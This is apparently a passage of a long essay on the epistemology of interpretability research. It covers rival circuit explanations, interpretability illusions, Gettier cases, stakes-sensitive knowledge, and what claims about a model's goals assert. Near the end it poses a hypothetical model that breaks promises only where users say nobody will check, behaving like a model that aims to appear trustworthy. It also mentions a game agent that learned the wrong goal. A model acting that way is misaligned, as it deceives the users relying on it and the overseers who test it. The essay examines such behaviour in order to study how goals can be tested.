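To compare the accounts, Wu and colleagues tried to turn each into a compact proof of the networks' accuracy. Proofs based on their own account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, in about a third of the time it took to run every input. Proofs based on the coset account never guaranteed more than 0%, because that account doesn't specify what a neuron's total should be when the numbers fail to cancel, so the proof must allow for the worst case. Wu and colleagues point out that this is not strong evidence that the coset account is false, since a cleverer proof might have done better. But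 they also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that they knew could not work as the coset account describes, and the results went in the same direction, so those interventions had provided little reason to prefer the coset account.

The new account also has exceptions. It gave no useful guarantee for about half of the networks, and in many of these the researchers could see where the weights departed from the account. The two older observations, that each neuron uses a single representation and that its numbers are nearly constant on cosets, held in every network they examined.

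### Counting the rivals

In that case, a better account explained why the earlier ones had seemed right. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests would single out one explanation even if researchers could check every candidate. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, *A* and *B*, is 1. Then they compared two ways of searching for an explanation.

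One way to explain a network is to find a circuit and then interpret it. They ran every possible circuit by itself and kept those that always gave the right answer. For each one, they listed every way to read its neurons as logic gates (such as "and" or "or") that fit the neurons' activity. They found 85 such circuits, with an average of 536 readings each, or 45,543 in total.

The other way is to choose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. They tried two:

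- Check whether at least one input is 1, check whether they are not both 1, and answer 1 if both checks succeed.
- Check whether only *A* is 1, check whether only *B* is 1, and answer 1 if either check succeeds.

Researchers searched for groups of neurons that could represent the intermediate results of two algorithms, and tested these groups by swapping their values between runs. They found 159 ways to place these results in the network that scored perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

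Larger networks had more competing explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had a single perfect placement, and none had a single reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone.

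These totals overstate the disagreement in one respect. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. But a network may contain two copies of a mechanism, in which case both explanations can locate it correctly. Different neurons can also carry different intermediate results. A neuron that has the same activity when only *A* is 1 as when only *B* is 1 can stand for "at least one input is 1" but not for "only *A* is 1", and the reverse may be true of its neighbour. The explanations contradict each other only if each is presented as the only way the network gets its answer. Many published explanations are presented that way, or let readers assume it.

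The tests were also weak. A circuit passed if it worked alone, and the researchers didn't require evidence that the excluded neurons made no difference. "Exclusive or" has only four possible inputs, apart from the small random noise the researchers added, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. Researchers can test a language model on far more inputs, but it also has far more parts that could match an explanation by coincidence. Méloux and colleagues are right that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to show why it would.

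### A translation that does the work

How many explanations fit a network depends largely on how freely researchers may translate between its activity and an algorithm's variables. The simplest translation pairs each variable with certain neurons. A more flexible, linear translation first rotates the space of activations, so that a variable can correspond to a direction across many neurons. But networks may also store information in curved, non-linear patterns, and the definition of a match between algorithm and network does not rule these out.

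Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit on the translation, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs the task, given some mild assumptions. The network must be large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order, and the possible inputs must be items that one could list, such as strings of text. Two further assumptions do most of the work. In rough outline, the argument is:

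1. No two inputs produce the same activations in a layer, so the activations identify the input.
2. A flexible enough translation can therefore assign to those activations whatever value the algorithm's variable has on that input.
3. When a researcher swaps in a value from another input, the algorithm gives some answer, and for every answer there are activations in that layer that make the network give it.
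4. The translation can turn the swapped value into such activations, and the network then gives the answer the algorithm predicted.

The network passes every test, but only because the translation contains the algorithm.

Such translations can be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the indirect-object task. Their algorithm had one variable, which records whether the names occur in the order "Mary, John, Mary" or "Mary, John, John". With a non-linear translation, the algorithm matched the models on 100% of swaps even before training, when the weights were random and the models could not do the task. A linear translation came close to a perfect match only for the fully trained model.

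That contrast seems to favour linear translations, but Sutter and colleagues admit that they cannot justify the preference formally. Evidence that some networks store information non-linearly also counts against the preference. Allowing only linear translations doesn't remove the problem entirely either, since *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even a rotation can rely on a neuron that plays no causal role in the model.

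### The reply from generalization

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but deny that it is a disaster. They distinguish whether a network implements an algorithm from whether the algorithm explains what the network does. On their view, a network implements an algorithm if some translation lets people control the network through the algorithm's variables. By that minimal standard, a network implements every algorithm the theorem covers. But most of those algorithms explain very little, because a good explanation also helps people predict what the system will do with new inputs or after more training.

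In one example, a child sees two pairs of pictures and judges whether the pictures match in both pairs or differ in both. The child succeeds with shapes and faces. If the child follows the three-step algorithm for that task, the same method should work for arrows pointing up and down. A translation tailored to the shapes and faces would give us no basis for predicting how the child would do with arrows.

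An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this reply. They trained the non-linear translation on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, and the match no longer held. Their theorem guarantees that a perfect translation exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that a learned translation would work on new inputs. Researchers can therefore expose many worthless translations by leaving some names out of training and testing on those names.

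The claim that an untrained network implements the algorithm in any useful sense is less convincing. The person controlling it needs a translation that already contains the answers, much as someone could "play chess" with a pile of stones by consulting a table that assigns a move to each arrangement. Geiger and colleagues would reply that this intuition is about good explanation, and that the choice of word matters little. A bigger limitation is that generalization can't separate rival explanations that generalize equally well. Both algorithms for "exclusive or" are correct on every possible input. If both also predict the effects of every swap, new inputs give no reason to choose between them.

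### Rivals and levels

Some explanations differ without competing. Geiger and colleagues point out that the same training run can be described as stochastic gradient descent (a general method for adjusting weights), as Adam (a particular version of that method), or as Adam with a particular step size. All three descriptions are true, and each adds detail to the one before.

One can test whether two explanations conflict by comparing what each predicts when someone changes the same part of the same network on the same input. If the predictions differ, at least one explanation is wrong. If only one explanation makes a prediction, both may be right. In the card networks, "each neuron uses a single representation" and "each neuron's numbers are constant on cosets" are compatible, and Wu and colleagues proved that together they are equivalent to a property that their own account ascribes to single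 neurons. The two earlier teams did contradict each other, however, on whether the hidden layer multiplies matrices.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence without stating either interpretation. For each of two networks, they make variants by changing parts outside the circuit, which should not change the interpretation. Then they check whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variant more than those of the other network. The score is 1 if either is equally likely to be closer, and 0 if the network's own variant is always closer.

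They first tried this on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high, pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01. The score thus reflects degrees of similarity as well as exact equivalence. On the indirect-object task, networks within the GPT-2 family resembled one another, as did those within the Pythia family, but the average score between the families was only 0.13. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

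The method can show that two networks probably work alike, which would let researchers study the smaller one, but not which interpretation of either network is right. It also depends on someone having found the circuit correctly. Because it compares activations by linear translation, it relies on an assumption that Sutter's theorem calls into question. Sun and Toneva define interpretations relative to a chosen level of detail because they found that a definition without one gave absurd results.

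### Claiming only what the rivals share

When several explanations still fit a network, the most cautious response is to assert only what they have in common. This works well for the card networks. Someone who said in 2023 that each neuron uses a single representation and is nearly constant on cosets would have been right about every network that Wu and colleagues later examined, including those nobody yet understands. That claim is informative, and it does not depend on which of the three accounts is best.

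In other cases, little would be left. The two algorithms for "exclusive or" share no intermediate result, so their only common ground is that the network computes "exclusive or", which was already known before anyone examined its internals. If researchers allow any translation, then by Sutter's theorem the common ground of all the matching algorithms shrinks to the network's ordinary inputs and outputs. The common ground also depends on which rival explanations people have thought of. Méloux and colleagues could list every circuit in a network with six hidden neurons, but nobody can do this for a language model, and a new rival may contradict something all the current ones agree on.

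### Stating the assumptions

The alternative is to keep the more specific claim and state the assumptions that select it. Lin and Liu, in *Position*, take this practice from econometrics, where researchers who claim that one thing causes another normally state the conditions under which their data would show it. Their slogan is "validation is not identification". A high faithfulness score validates a circuit but does not identify it as the mechanism unless certain further assumptions hold, and these differ by method:

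| Method | Assumptions that the usual score does not test |
|---|---|
| Replacing activations with those from another run | The circuit includes every relevant route, and the replacement does not activate a normally dormant one |
| Sparse autoencoders | The features are the ones the network itself uses, and they do not split into simpler ones |
| Matching an algorithm to a network | The search found a real correspondence and did not create one |
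| Deleting a concept from the activations | The network stores the concept in one place, and the deletion removes all of it |

Some of these assumptions have already failed. Lin and Liu cite a study in which about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data, which is hard to explain if both autoencoders had learned the network's own features.

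Under one proposal, authors would say in the abstract whether a claim is causal and name the strategy that supports it. The paper would then list its assumptions, give a test or a possible refutation for each of the main ones, and explain how the conclusions would change if they failed. Lin and Liu read ten papers and found no section devoted to such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. A second audit reported none in 30 papers, but it is weaker evidence because its coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, and so could not have found a section in the main text.

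For the indirect-object circuit, one assumption would be that the 26 heads include every route by which the model finds the name. Wang and colleagues' worst-case search had already given them reason to doubt this. Listing the assumption would have made clear that the paper's evidence supported "these heads are one way the model does this" much better than "this is how the model does it".

Disclosing an assumption doesn't make it true, and authors could copy a standard list into every paper. Lin and Liu acknowledge this risk and want reviewers to look for assumptions that could fail. Disclosure is most useful when the rival explanations have too little in common for the shared part to be worth reporting. Sutter and colleagues' results, for example, still allow a claim like "if the model stores the order of the names linearly, it does so in this layer". That claim can be true and well supported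 even if the model stores the order in some other way, but nobody can use it to tell where the order is until someone finds out whether the model stores it linearly.

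## When does a partial explanation amount to knowledge?

Someone who accepts Wang and colleagues' account of the indirect-object circuit might claim to know three different things:

- A prediction: on the next sentence from the templates, GPT-2 small will prefer the indirect object.
- A hedged claim about parts: on these templates, 26 heads, with the MLPs running, reproduce 87% of the average logit difference.
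- A reason: GPT-2 small prefers "Mary" because some heads turn attention away from the repeated "John" and others copy the name that remains.

A person can know one of these without knowing the others, and each runs into trouble with different conditions on knowledge.

### Predictions, parts and reasons

GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name in fewer than 1% of these sentences, so anyone who predicts that it will prefer the right one, the indirect object, will nearly always be correct, but may still not have knowledge. Suppose a woman holds one of a million tickets in a fair lottery. Before the draw, her belief that the ticket will lose has a 99.9999% chance of being true, yet most philosophers deny that she knows it. In *Reliabilist Justification (or Knowledge) as a Good Truth-Ratio*, Adler (2005) uses a variant of this case against reliabilists, who hold that a belief is justified, or is knowledge,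 if the process behind it yields a high enough share of true beliefs. If a 99.9999% chance of being true isn't enough for knowledge, the observer's 99% isn't enough either. The observer can still know the weaker claim that the model will very probably prefer the indirect object.

Knowing the mechanism can help because the prediction then rests on more than a success rate. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) discusses people who trust a usually accurate algorithm that relies on the wrong features. Their success depends on luck built into the method, so their beliefs resemble beliefs based on statistics alone. A compact proof that guarantees the right answer on the prompt in question avoids the lottery problem, because it leaves no chance of error.

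The claim about the 26 heads is easier to know in one respect, because it allows for failures. If the model prefers "John" in the next sentence, the prediction was wrong, but the claim about the heads can still be true. Knowing the claim still requires the right kind of evidence. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) warns that a component can matter to a behaviour without doing what researchers think it does. In one of its examples, briefly silencing a region of a zebra finch's brain makes the bird's singing break down at once, but the singing recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The brief silencing evidently disrupted other regions too, so the breakdown did not show what the silenced region does. Similarly, someone who deletes a head and sees the model fail may know that the head matters without knowing that it copies names.

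Knowing why the model prefers "Mary" requires more, since the heads must have the roles the explanation gives them and must produce the preference in the sentence being explained. But it doesn't require being able to predict the next case. Cartwright could know that hot soil killed some of her camellias without knowing which of the next batch would die. Similarly, a researcher can establish by intervention that the word "necklace" caused one error without knowing which other words would cause one.

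### Beliefs that are true by luck

The modern discussion of luck began with a 1963 paper by the philosopher Edmund Gettier. In one of his cases, which *Learning Ex Nihilo* (2019) retells, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. Smith infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Boston, although he has no idea where Brown is. Jones turns out not to own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Boston. Smith's belief is true and he has good reason for it, yet few philosophers would say that he knows it. *Learning Ex Nihilo* argues that he does, but only at the weakest of five levels of knowledge.

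A popular way to exclude such cases is the safety condition, which the philosopher Ernest Sosa introduced in 1999. According to *Truth and Subjunctive Theories of Knowledge* (2021), the condition requires a belief to be true in all the closest possible worlds in which the person holds it. Less formally, the person could not easily have held the belief and been wrong. Smith fails this test because Brown could easily have been somewhere else. The lottery player arguably fails it too, since her ticket would have won if a few balls had fallen differently. The philosopher Timothy Williamson regards safety as necessary but not sufficient for knowledge.

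Alvin Goldman's example of the barn façades shows how a belief can be unsafe even when nothing goes wrong in forming it. A woman drives through countryside full of façades that look just like barns, and happens to look at the only real barn. She sees it clearly and correctly believes that it is a barn, but she could easily have been looking at a façade. *When is a Prediction Knowledge?* (2019) uses this example to question whether an AI system's predictions count as knowledge just because they are reliable.

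Safety needs an adjustment before it can apply to a network. The weights of GPT-2 small are fixed and would be the same in any situation close to the actual one, so a true claim about what one of its heads does would be true in all those situations. Even a lucky guess would therefore count as safe. Philosophers face the same problem with mathematics, where a theorem could not have been false. The usual remedy is to ask whether the same method could easily have produced a different, false belief. For a researcher, the close situations include picking a neighbouring neuron, drawing different prompts or starting from a rival explanation that passes the same tests.

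Anani and colleagues' guarantee for circuits removes one source of luck, since small changes to the examples cannot alter a certified verdict. But safety also requires the verdict to be true in all the close cases.

One objection is that this discussion is irrelevant to science. *Inductive Fallibilism* points out that in every Gettier case an all-knowing narrator announces the truth, while people inside the story can only collect more evidence, which is never conclusive. It argues that Gettier cases stop being troublesome once we no longer require knowledge to be true. Nobody announces the true mechanism of GPT-2 small, but researchers can still find out how often a method misleads them by trying it on other data, or on networks whose mechanism they know.

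### A neuron with several meanings

Researchers have found explanations that look right but do not reflect what the network does, called interpretability illusions. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes an early example. BERT is a language model from Google that can represent a sentence as a list of 768 numbers. Researchers often try to find out what one of these numbers, or neurons, stands for by looking at the sentences that give it the highest values.

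Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Someone who looked only at the Quora questions would have had a clear and convincing but wrong explanation of the neuron.

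Bolukbasi and colleagues tested how common this was using 624,712 sentences from four datasets. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top sentences or a random selection. Both found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons, but for only 4 of 29 random selections. The neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. The annotators also looked at 33 random directions (arbitrary combinations of all the neurons), and both found patterns for 27 of them, about the same proportion as for single neurons.

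Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three causes. Each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's activation space. Similar sentences also lie close together in that space, so the ten sentences furthest in any direction tend to have something in common. And some annotators found patterns much more readily than others.

The belief that neuron 221 detects questions about songs is false, so it fails the truth condition for knowledge. Luck matters only when a belief is true. Bolukbasi and colleagues did find some neurons with a consistent meaning. As the activity of one neuron increased, for instance, the word "quick" became steadily rarer. For about 1.6% of the pairs of neurons and common words they checked, far more than chance would produce, the word's frequency rose steadily with the neuron's activity in all four datasets or fell steadily in all four. If a researcher happened to pick a neuron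 with a consistent meaning and read the correct label off the top Quora questions, her belief would be true by luck, like that of the driver who looks at the only real barn. She could still know the narrower claim that the Quora questions with the highest activity fit the label.

### A direction that does nothing

Looking at top sentences is a weak method because it involves no intervention. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that interventions can mislead too. They studied patching along a direction, in which researchers replace only the part of a layer's activity that lies along a chosen combination of neurons. They first show the problem in a network with three hidden neurons. For an input *x*, the neurons have the values

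*h*₁ = *x*, *h*₂ = 0, *h*₃ = *x*

and the output is

0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃ = *x*

The first neuron varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant. Only the third carries the input to the output.

Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in values from a run on 5. Patching *h*₃ changes the output to 5, as it should. Patching along the direction that combines *h*₁ and *h*₂ equally also changes it to 5. Of these two neurons, only *h*₁ differs between the runs, but the patch spreads the difference over both. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The direction seems to carry the input, although it contributes nothing to the output in an ordinary run.

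Makelov and colleagues then looked for a similar case in GPT-2 small. They first searched the MLP of layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little, for the direction that best reversed the S-inhibition heads' position signal. They then repeated the search in the residual stream just after that layer. They tested each direction on names, objects and templates they had not used in the search.

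| What they patched | Fall in the logit difference | Sentences where the model switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| The MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The residual-stream direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of more than 100% means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average. The MLP direction loses most of its effect without the part that cannot influence the output, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the model's preference for the right name. The residual-stream direction passes both tests. The researchers also found an MLP direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

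Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They apply the test of removing the disconnected part to the three-neuron network and find that even *h*₃ fails. Some combinations of *h*₂ and *h*₃ cancel out in the output, so part of the *h*₃ direction is disconnected too. Without that part, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. They also regard switching the answer in 4% of sentences as a failure to find anything. In their own experiments, they reached about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. They add that the logit difference can mislead, because it falls by half when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, even though the answer stays the same.

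Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so three components with an effect of this size could together change the answer. They also admit that calling an explanation illusory assumes there is a true one, which is hard to define. The MLP might contain two meaningful directions whose effects normally cancel out, but they consider this unlikely because linear algebra guarantees that the misleading direction exists, whatever the MLP has learned.

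The reply shows that a direction can fail the test and still be genuine, but it doesn't weaken the experiment with random weights, which doesn't depend on that test. If researchers can find such a direction in an MLP that has learned nothing, finding one in the trained MLP is very poor evidence that the MLP carries the signal. Both teams also locate the signal in the residual stream after layer 8.

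This example can be turned into a Gettier case. Suppose a researcher finds only the MLP direction, concludes that it carries the position signal, and infers that some direction in layer 8 carries it. If Makelov and colleagues are right, the first conclusion is false, but the second is true because of the residual-stream direction, which the researcher has never examined. Smith's belief is likewise true because of where Brown is.

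### Simplifications that fail on new data

An explanation can also be accurate on familiar inputs and fail on new ones. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to close brackets in the right order, as in "( [ ] )", using 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. The models were almost perfect on new arrangements of brackets and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

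The researchers then simplified the numbers that determine where the second layer attends, keeping only the few dimensions where they varied most. With as few as four dimensions, the simplified model gave nearly the same answers as the original on familiar arrangements but differed considerably on new ones. It seemed to capture whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, which is often enough in familiar cases. It seemed to miss finer distinctions that the original relies on. A different simplification, which made each position attend to only one other, matched the original everywhere except on deeper nesting, where it did slightly better.

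Larger models trained on Java code showed a similar gap. When the researchers simplified one attention head, the model agreed with the original on 75% of the repeated words in Java but on as few as 61% in other programming languages. Agreement was no worse in some cases, such as Java code nested more deeply than the training code. Friedman and colleagues studied only fairly small models and simplified one component at a time.

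These results bear mainly on predictions. Two people may use the same simplified model to correctly predict the original network's answer to the same familiar prompt. If one of them works only with familiar prompts, her prediction was safe, but if the other often gets prompts from new programming languages, his could easily have been wrong. Whether someone knows what a network will do next therefore depends partly on which inputs are likely to come up, and an explanation of the network doesn't determine that.

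Some illusions are easy to detect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparing every finding with what the same method returns on a randomized network. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper similarly analyses a version of BERT with random weights. A simple classifier could still use its activations to predict, to some extent, whether a film review was positive.

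A method that fails this comparison clearly doesn't produce safe beliefs. Passing may not be enough to make its beliefs safe, because the researcher already knows that the network has learned something. A network that does the same task in a different way is a closer possibility than one that does nothing, and comparison with a random network can't rule it out.

### Knowledge from a false premise

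Ted Warfield thinks people can sometimes gain knowledge by relying on a falsehood, although all these cases suggest that nobody can. In his example, a speaker with 100 handouts counts 53 people at his talk and concludes that he has enough. There are actually 52 people, but it seems absurd to deny that he knows he has enough handouts. In Peter Klein's example, a girl's parents tell her that Santa Claus will put presents under the tree. She infers that there will be presents on Christmas morning, and Klein holds that she knows this.

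The main objection is that these people's knowledge doesn't come from the falsehood. According to *Knowledge Despite Falsehood*, each case contains a true proposition close to the false one that is enough to justify the conclusion. Someone whose watch is slightly wrong also has good evidence that it is *about* three o'clock, and believes this at least dispositionally. Hofmann and Kohl (2025), in *No Knowledge from Falsehood but from Reflective Knowledge*, doubt that people always have these extra beliefs. On their account, the speaker relies on two things he knows about his own method: his count came to 53, and such counts are accurate to within about five people. He can infer from these that there are fewer than 100 people, whether or not he also believes that there are exactly 53. In the Santa case, they think the girl knows that there were presents in earlier years, and that this is enough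 to support her conclusion.

Hofmann and Kohl add that Warfield needs some way to distinguish his cases from Gettier's, where people also reason from a false premise but fail to gain knowledge. One difference is that the speaker's conclusion is true because of the number of people in the room, which he counted almost correctly, while Smith's is true because of Brown, who has nothing to do with Jones's car. This difference fits the examples, but turning it into a general rule would take more work.

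When a circuit is slightly wrong, the dispute matters less than it seems, because both sides can agree that some conclusions drawn from it are knowledge. Wang and colleagues' formula for the effects of the position and name signals, 2.31 *p* + 0.99 *t*, has an average error of about 0.25. If a researcher reverses the position signal and leaves the name signal alone, the formula gives −2.31 + 0.99 = −1.32. She can conclude that the model will prefer the wrong name on average, because even an error several times larger than usual would not change this. But any error at all would undermine the conclusion that the value will be exactly −1.32.

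Hofmann and Kohl's account requires a researcher to know roughly how large the error in her explanation can be. They likewise think people should read scientific models as placing a quantity within a range. The range has to be relevant to the conclusion she draws. The circuit's 87% score, for instance, is an average, so it is weak evidence about any one sentence. Some errors have no size. The claim that GPT-2 small removes every repeated name fails for sentences in which both names occur twice because it describes the wrong procedure, and no margin of error can correct that.

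### Is understanding a kind of knowledge?

Someone can know the reason for a behaviour without understanding it. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, gives the example of a child who hears that faulty wiring caused a house fire. The child knows why the house burned down but can't explain how faulty wiring starts a fire. Wei expresses the difference in logical notation, where K means "the person knows that" and *t* : *φ* means that *t* explains *φ*.

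- Knowing why *φ*: for some *t*₁, K(*t*₁ : *φ*)
- Understanding why *φ*: for some *t*₁ and *t*₂, K(*t*₂ : (*t*₁ : *φ*))

Someone who understands a model's behavior knows what explains it and also how that explains it. A reader who remembers only that "the name mover heads did it" knows, at best, why the model chose "Mary". They begin to understand the choice once they can also say how attending to a name raises its logit.

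In Wei's notation, understanding is still a matter of knowing something. Stephen Grimm and Kareem Khalifa take this side of the philosophical debate. Grimm holds that understanding why something happened is knowing its causes. Khalifa holds that people understand better as they learn more of the correct explanations and as their knowledge gets closer to that of scientists. Wei describes Khalifa's scale as running from minimal through everyday and scientific to ideal understanding, so on this view the child understands the fire a little.

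Jonathan Kvanvig imagines someone who reads a history of the Comanche people and can answer every question about why they came to dominate the southern plains. Her answers are all true, but only by luck, because she could just as easily have picked up an inaccurate book. Kvanvig says she understands the subject without knowing the facts. Alison Hills, by contrast, holds that understanding consists of abilities, such as explaining something in one's own words and working out what would follow if the reasons were different. People can't pass on these abilities simply by telling us, as they can with facts.

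Defenders of the knowledge view can answer both arguments. Grimm holds that understanding is just as vulnerable to luck as other knowledge. If the book's author had invented an explanation that happened to be correct, it would be odd to say that the reader understands what happened. And the abilities Hills describes may come from knowing more, including how the causes depend on one another. Hills could reply that someone might memorize all these facts and still be unable to use them in a new case.

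In interpretability, the case about luck would be one where a student reads a sound paper in a literature full of illusory explanations. Kvanvig would say that she understands the network if she has grasped the paper's explanation, while Grimm would say that whether she understands it depends on how easily she could have been misled. The abilities Hills describes are easier to test. A researcher can ask the student what GPT-2 small will do if someone reverses the position signal, and then run the experiment. Passing many such tests is good evidence of understanding on either view.

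The two sides may also differ over errors. Kvanvig allows some falsehoods as long as they are not central, so someone can mislabel one of the backup heads and still understand the circuit. On the knowledge view, that person has true beliefs about most of the circuit but understands it less well than someone without the error. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) notes that Páez also doubts whether understanding why something happens must be factive once explanations contain idealizations. These allowances do not extend to an explanation whose central claim is false.

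### Do higher stakes raise the standard?

How much evidence a person needs for knowledge may also depend on what happens if they are wrong. The philosopher Keith DeRose imagines a couple who want to pay in a cheque on a Friday, find a long queue, and consider coming back on Saturday. The husband remembers that the bank was open on a recent Saturday. Given the same evidence, it seems right to say that he knows the bank will be open if nothing depends on the cheque, but wrong if they will lose a lot of money unless they pay it in by Monday.

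DeRose concludes that the standard for "know" is higher in some conversations than in others. Wei makes a similar point about understanding. A child who understands the Earth's orbit by classroom standards may not understand it by the standards of a university seminar. Jason Stanley goes further and holds that whether a person knows something depends partly on what is at stake for them.

Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath support a view like Stanley's with an argument about action:

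1. If someone knows something, it is reasonable for them to act on it.
2. When being wrong would be very costly, acting on a well-supported belief can be unreasonable.
3. So in such a case, the person doesn't know it.
4. With the same evidence and less at stake, the person might have known it.

Suppose the evidence leaves a 1% chance that a claim about how a model handles names is false. A blogger who relies on the claim gains 1 if it is true and loses 10 if it is false, for an expected gain of 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89. A hospital that relies on it to address medical letters also gains 1 if it is true, but loses 1,000 if letters go to the wrong patients, for an expected result of 0.99 − 10 = −9.01. The blogger can therefore reasonably act on the claim, but the hospital can't. Fantl and McGrath's argument implies that the blogger may know the claim is true while the hospital's engineers, who have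 read the same paper, do not.

Many philosophers find this hard to accept because it would mean that someone could lose knowledge simply by being offered a large bet, and regain it when the offer ends. Critics usually reject the first premise. Jessica Brown describes a surgeon who knows which kidney to remove but should still check the patient's notes before operating. If the surgeon does know, knowing something isn't always enough to justify acting on it. Critics can also explain the bank case differently. With more to lose, the husband may become less sure, or it may just sound careless to say that he knows. Researchers have tested stories like this on ordinary people, with mixed results.

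Brown's example is persuasive because the reason for checking the notes is the harm an error would do, and the surgeon's evidence doesn't become weaker when the potential harm is greater. But if she is right, "we know that the model does this" is not enough to show that a hospital may rely on it. On either view, the engineers need to find out how often the model fails on letters like theirs and weigh the harm from those failures against the effort of further tests.

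## What does a claim about a model's goals assert?

People who rely on an AI system often want to know what it is trying to achieve, which is a more general question than how it handles names. Fodor's example of wanting a beer relies on a law about goals. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, a person who wants *A* and believes that *B* is the best means to *A* will attempt *B*. The action depends on the belief as much as the desire, so two people who both want a beer will walk in different directions if one thinks it is in the fridge and the other thinks it is in the cellar.

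"This model has goal *G*" works in the same way. For every situation *s*, it makes a prediction:

If the model believes in *s* that action *a* is the best way to bring about *G*, and nothing interferes, it will attempt *a*.

Nobody will ever observe most of these situations. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a program that learned a video game by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. The program earned points for collecting a coin, but it learned to run to the right. "It wants the coin" and "it wants to go right" lead to the same predictions as long as the coin is at the right-hand end of the level, and to different ones only when someone moves the coin.

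### Exceptions that change the goal

The program can have the goal of getting the coin and still fail to get it. It might fall into a pit on the way, mistake a yellow rock for the coin, or have another goal that matters more at that moment, such as avoiding an enemy. But if it registers where the coin is, can reach it, has no stronger reason to do anything else and still runs past, that is evidence that it doesn't have that goal.

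The number of failures can matter less than their pattern. Suppose two models each make 10,000 promises to users. The first breaks 200, with no visible pattern. The second breaks 50, in exactly the 50 conversations where the user mentioned that nobody would check. The second model has the better record, but "it aims to keep its promises" fits the first model better, because the second behaves like a model that aims to *appear* to keep them.

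Adding "except in quoted speech" to the claim about the attention head left the rest of that claim intact. "Except when nobody is checking" is just as definite, but adding it to a claim about a model's goal changes which goal the claim attributes to the model.

A defender of the second model could also excuse its failure by saying that it wrongly believed those 50 users had released it from its promise. If we can attribute any belief to a model, we can make almost any behaviour fit almost any goal. As with Lange's runner, the excuse is acceptable only if there is evidence for it apart from the failure. Testing a claim about a model's goals therefore requires some independent way of finding out what the model believes.

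### A pattern or a state

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has a goal if people can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with that goal and suitable beliefs. He called this approach the intentional stance. People take it when they play against a chess computer. They can't follow its calculations, so they ask what a player who wanted to win would do. On this view, the claim that the computer wants to win is true because of a pattern in what it does and would do, and no part of the computer has to represent winning. Dennett gave the example of a programmer who said that a rival chess program thought it should get its queen out early. This was a good description of how the program played, although nothing inside it represented such a rule.

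Dennett's view allows exceptions, since a pattern can be real without being perfect. But it can be hard to tell which pattern a language model's behaviour fits. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that the usual ways of eliciting beliefs don't work on language models. An economist can find out whether a person thinks rain is more likely than snow by offering a choice between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows. A model can't receive the dollar, and might not care about it if it could.

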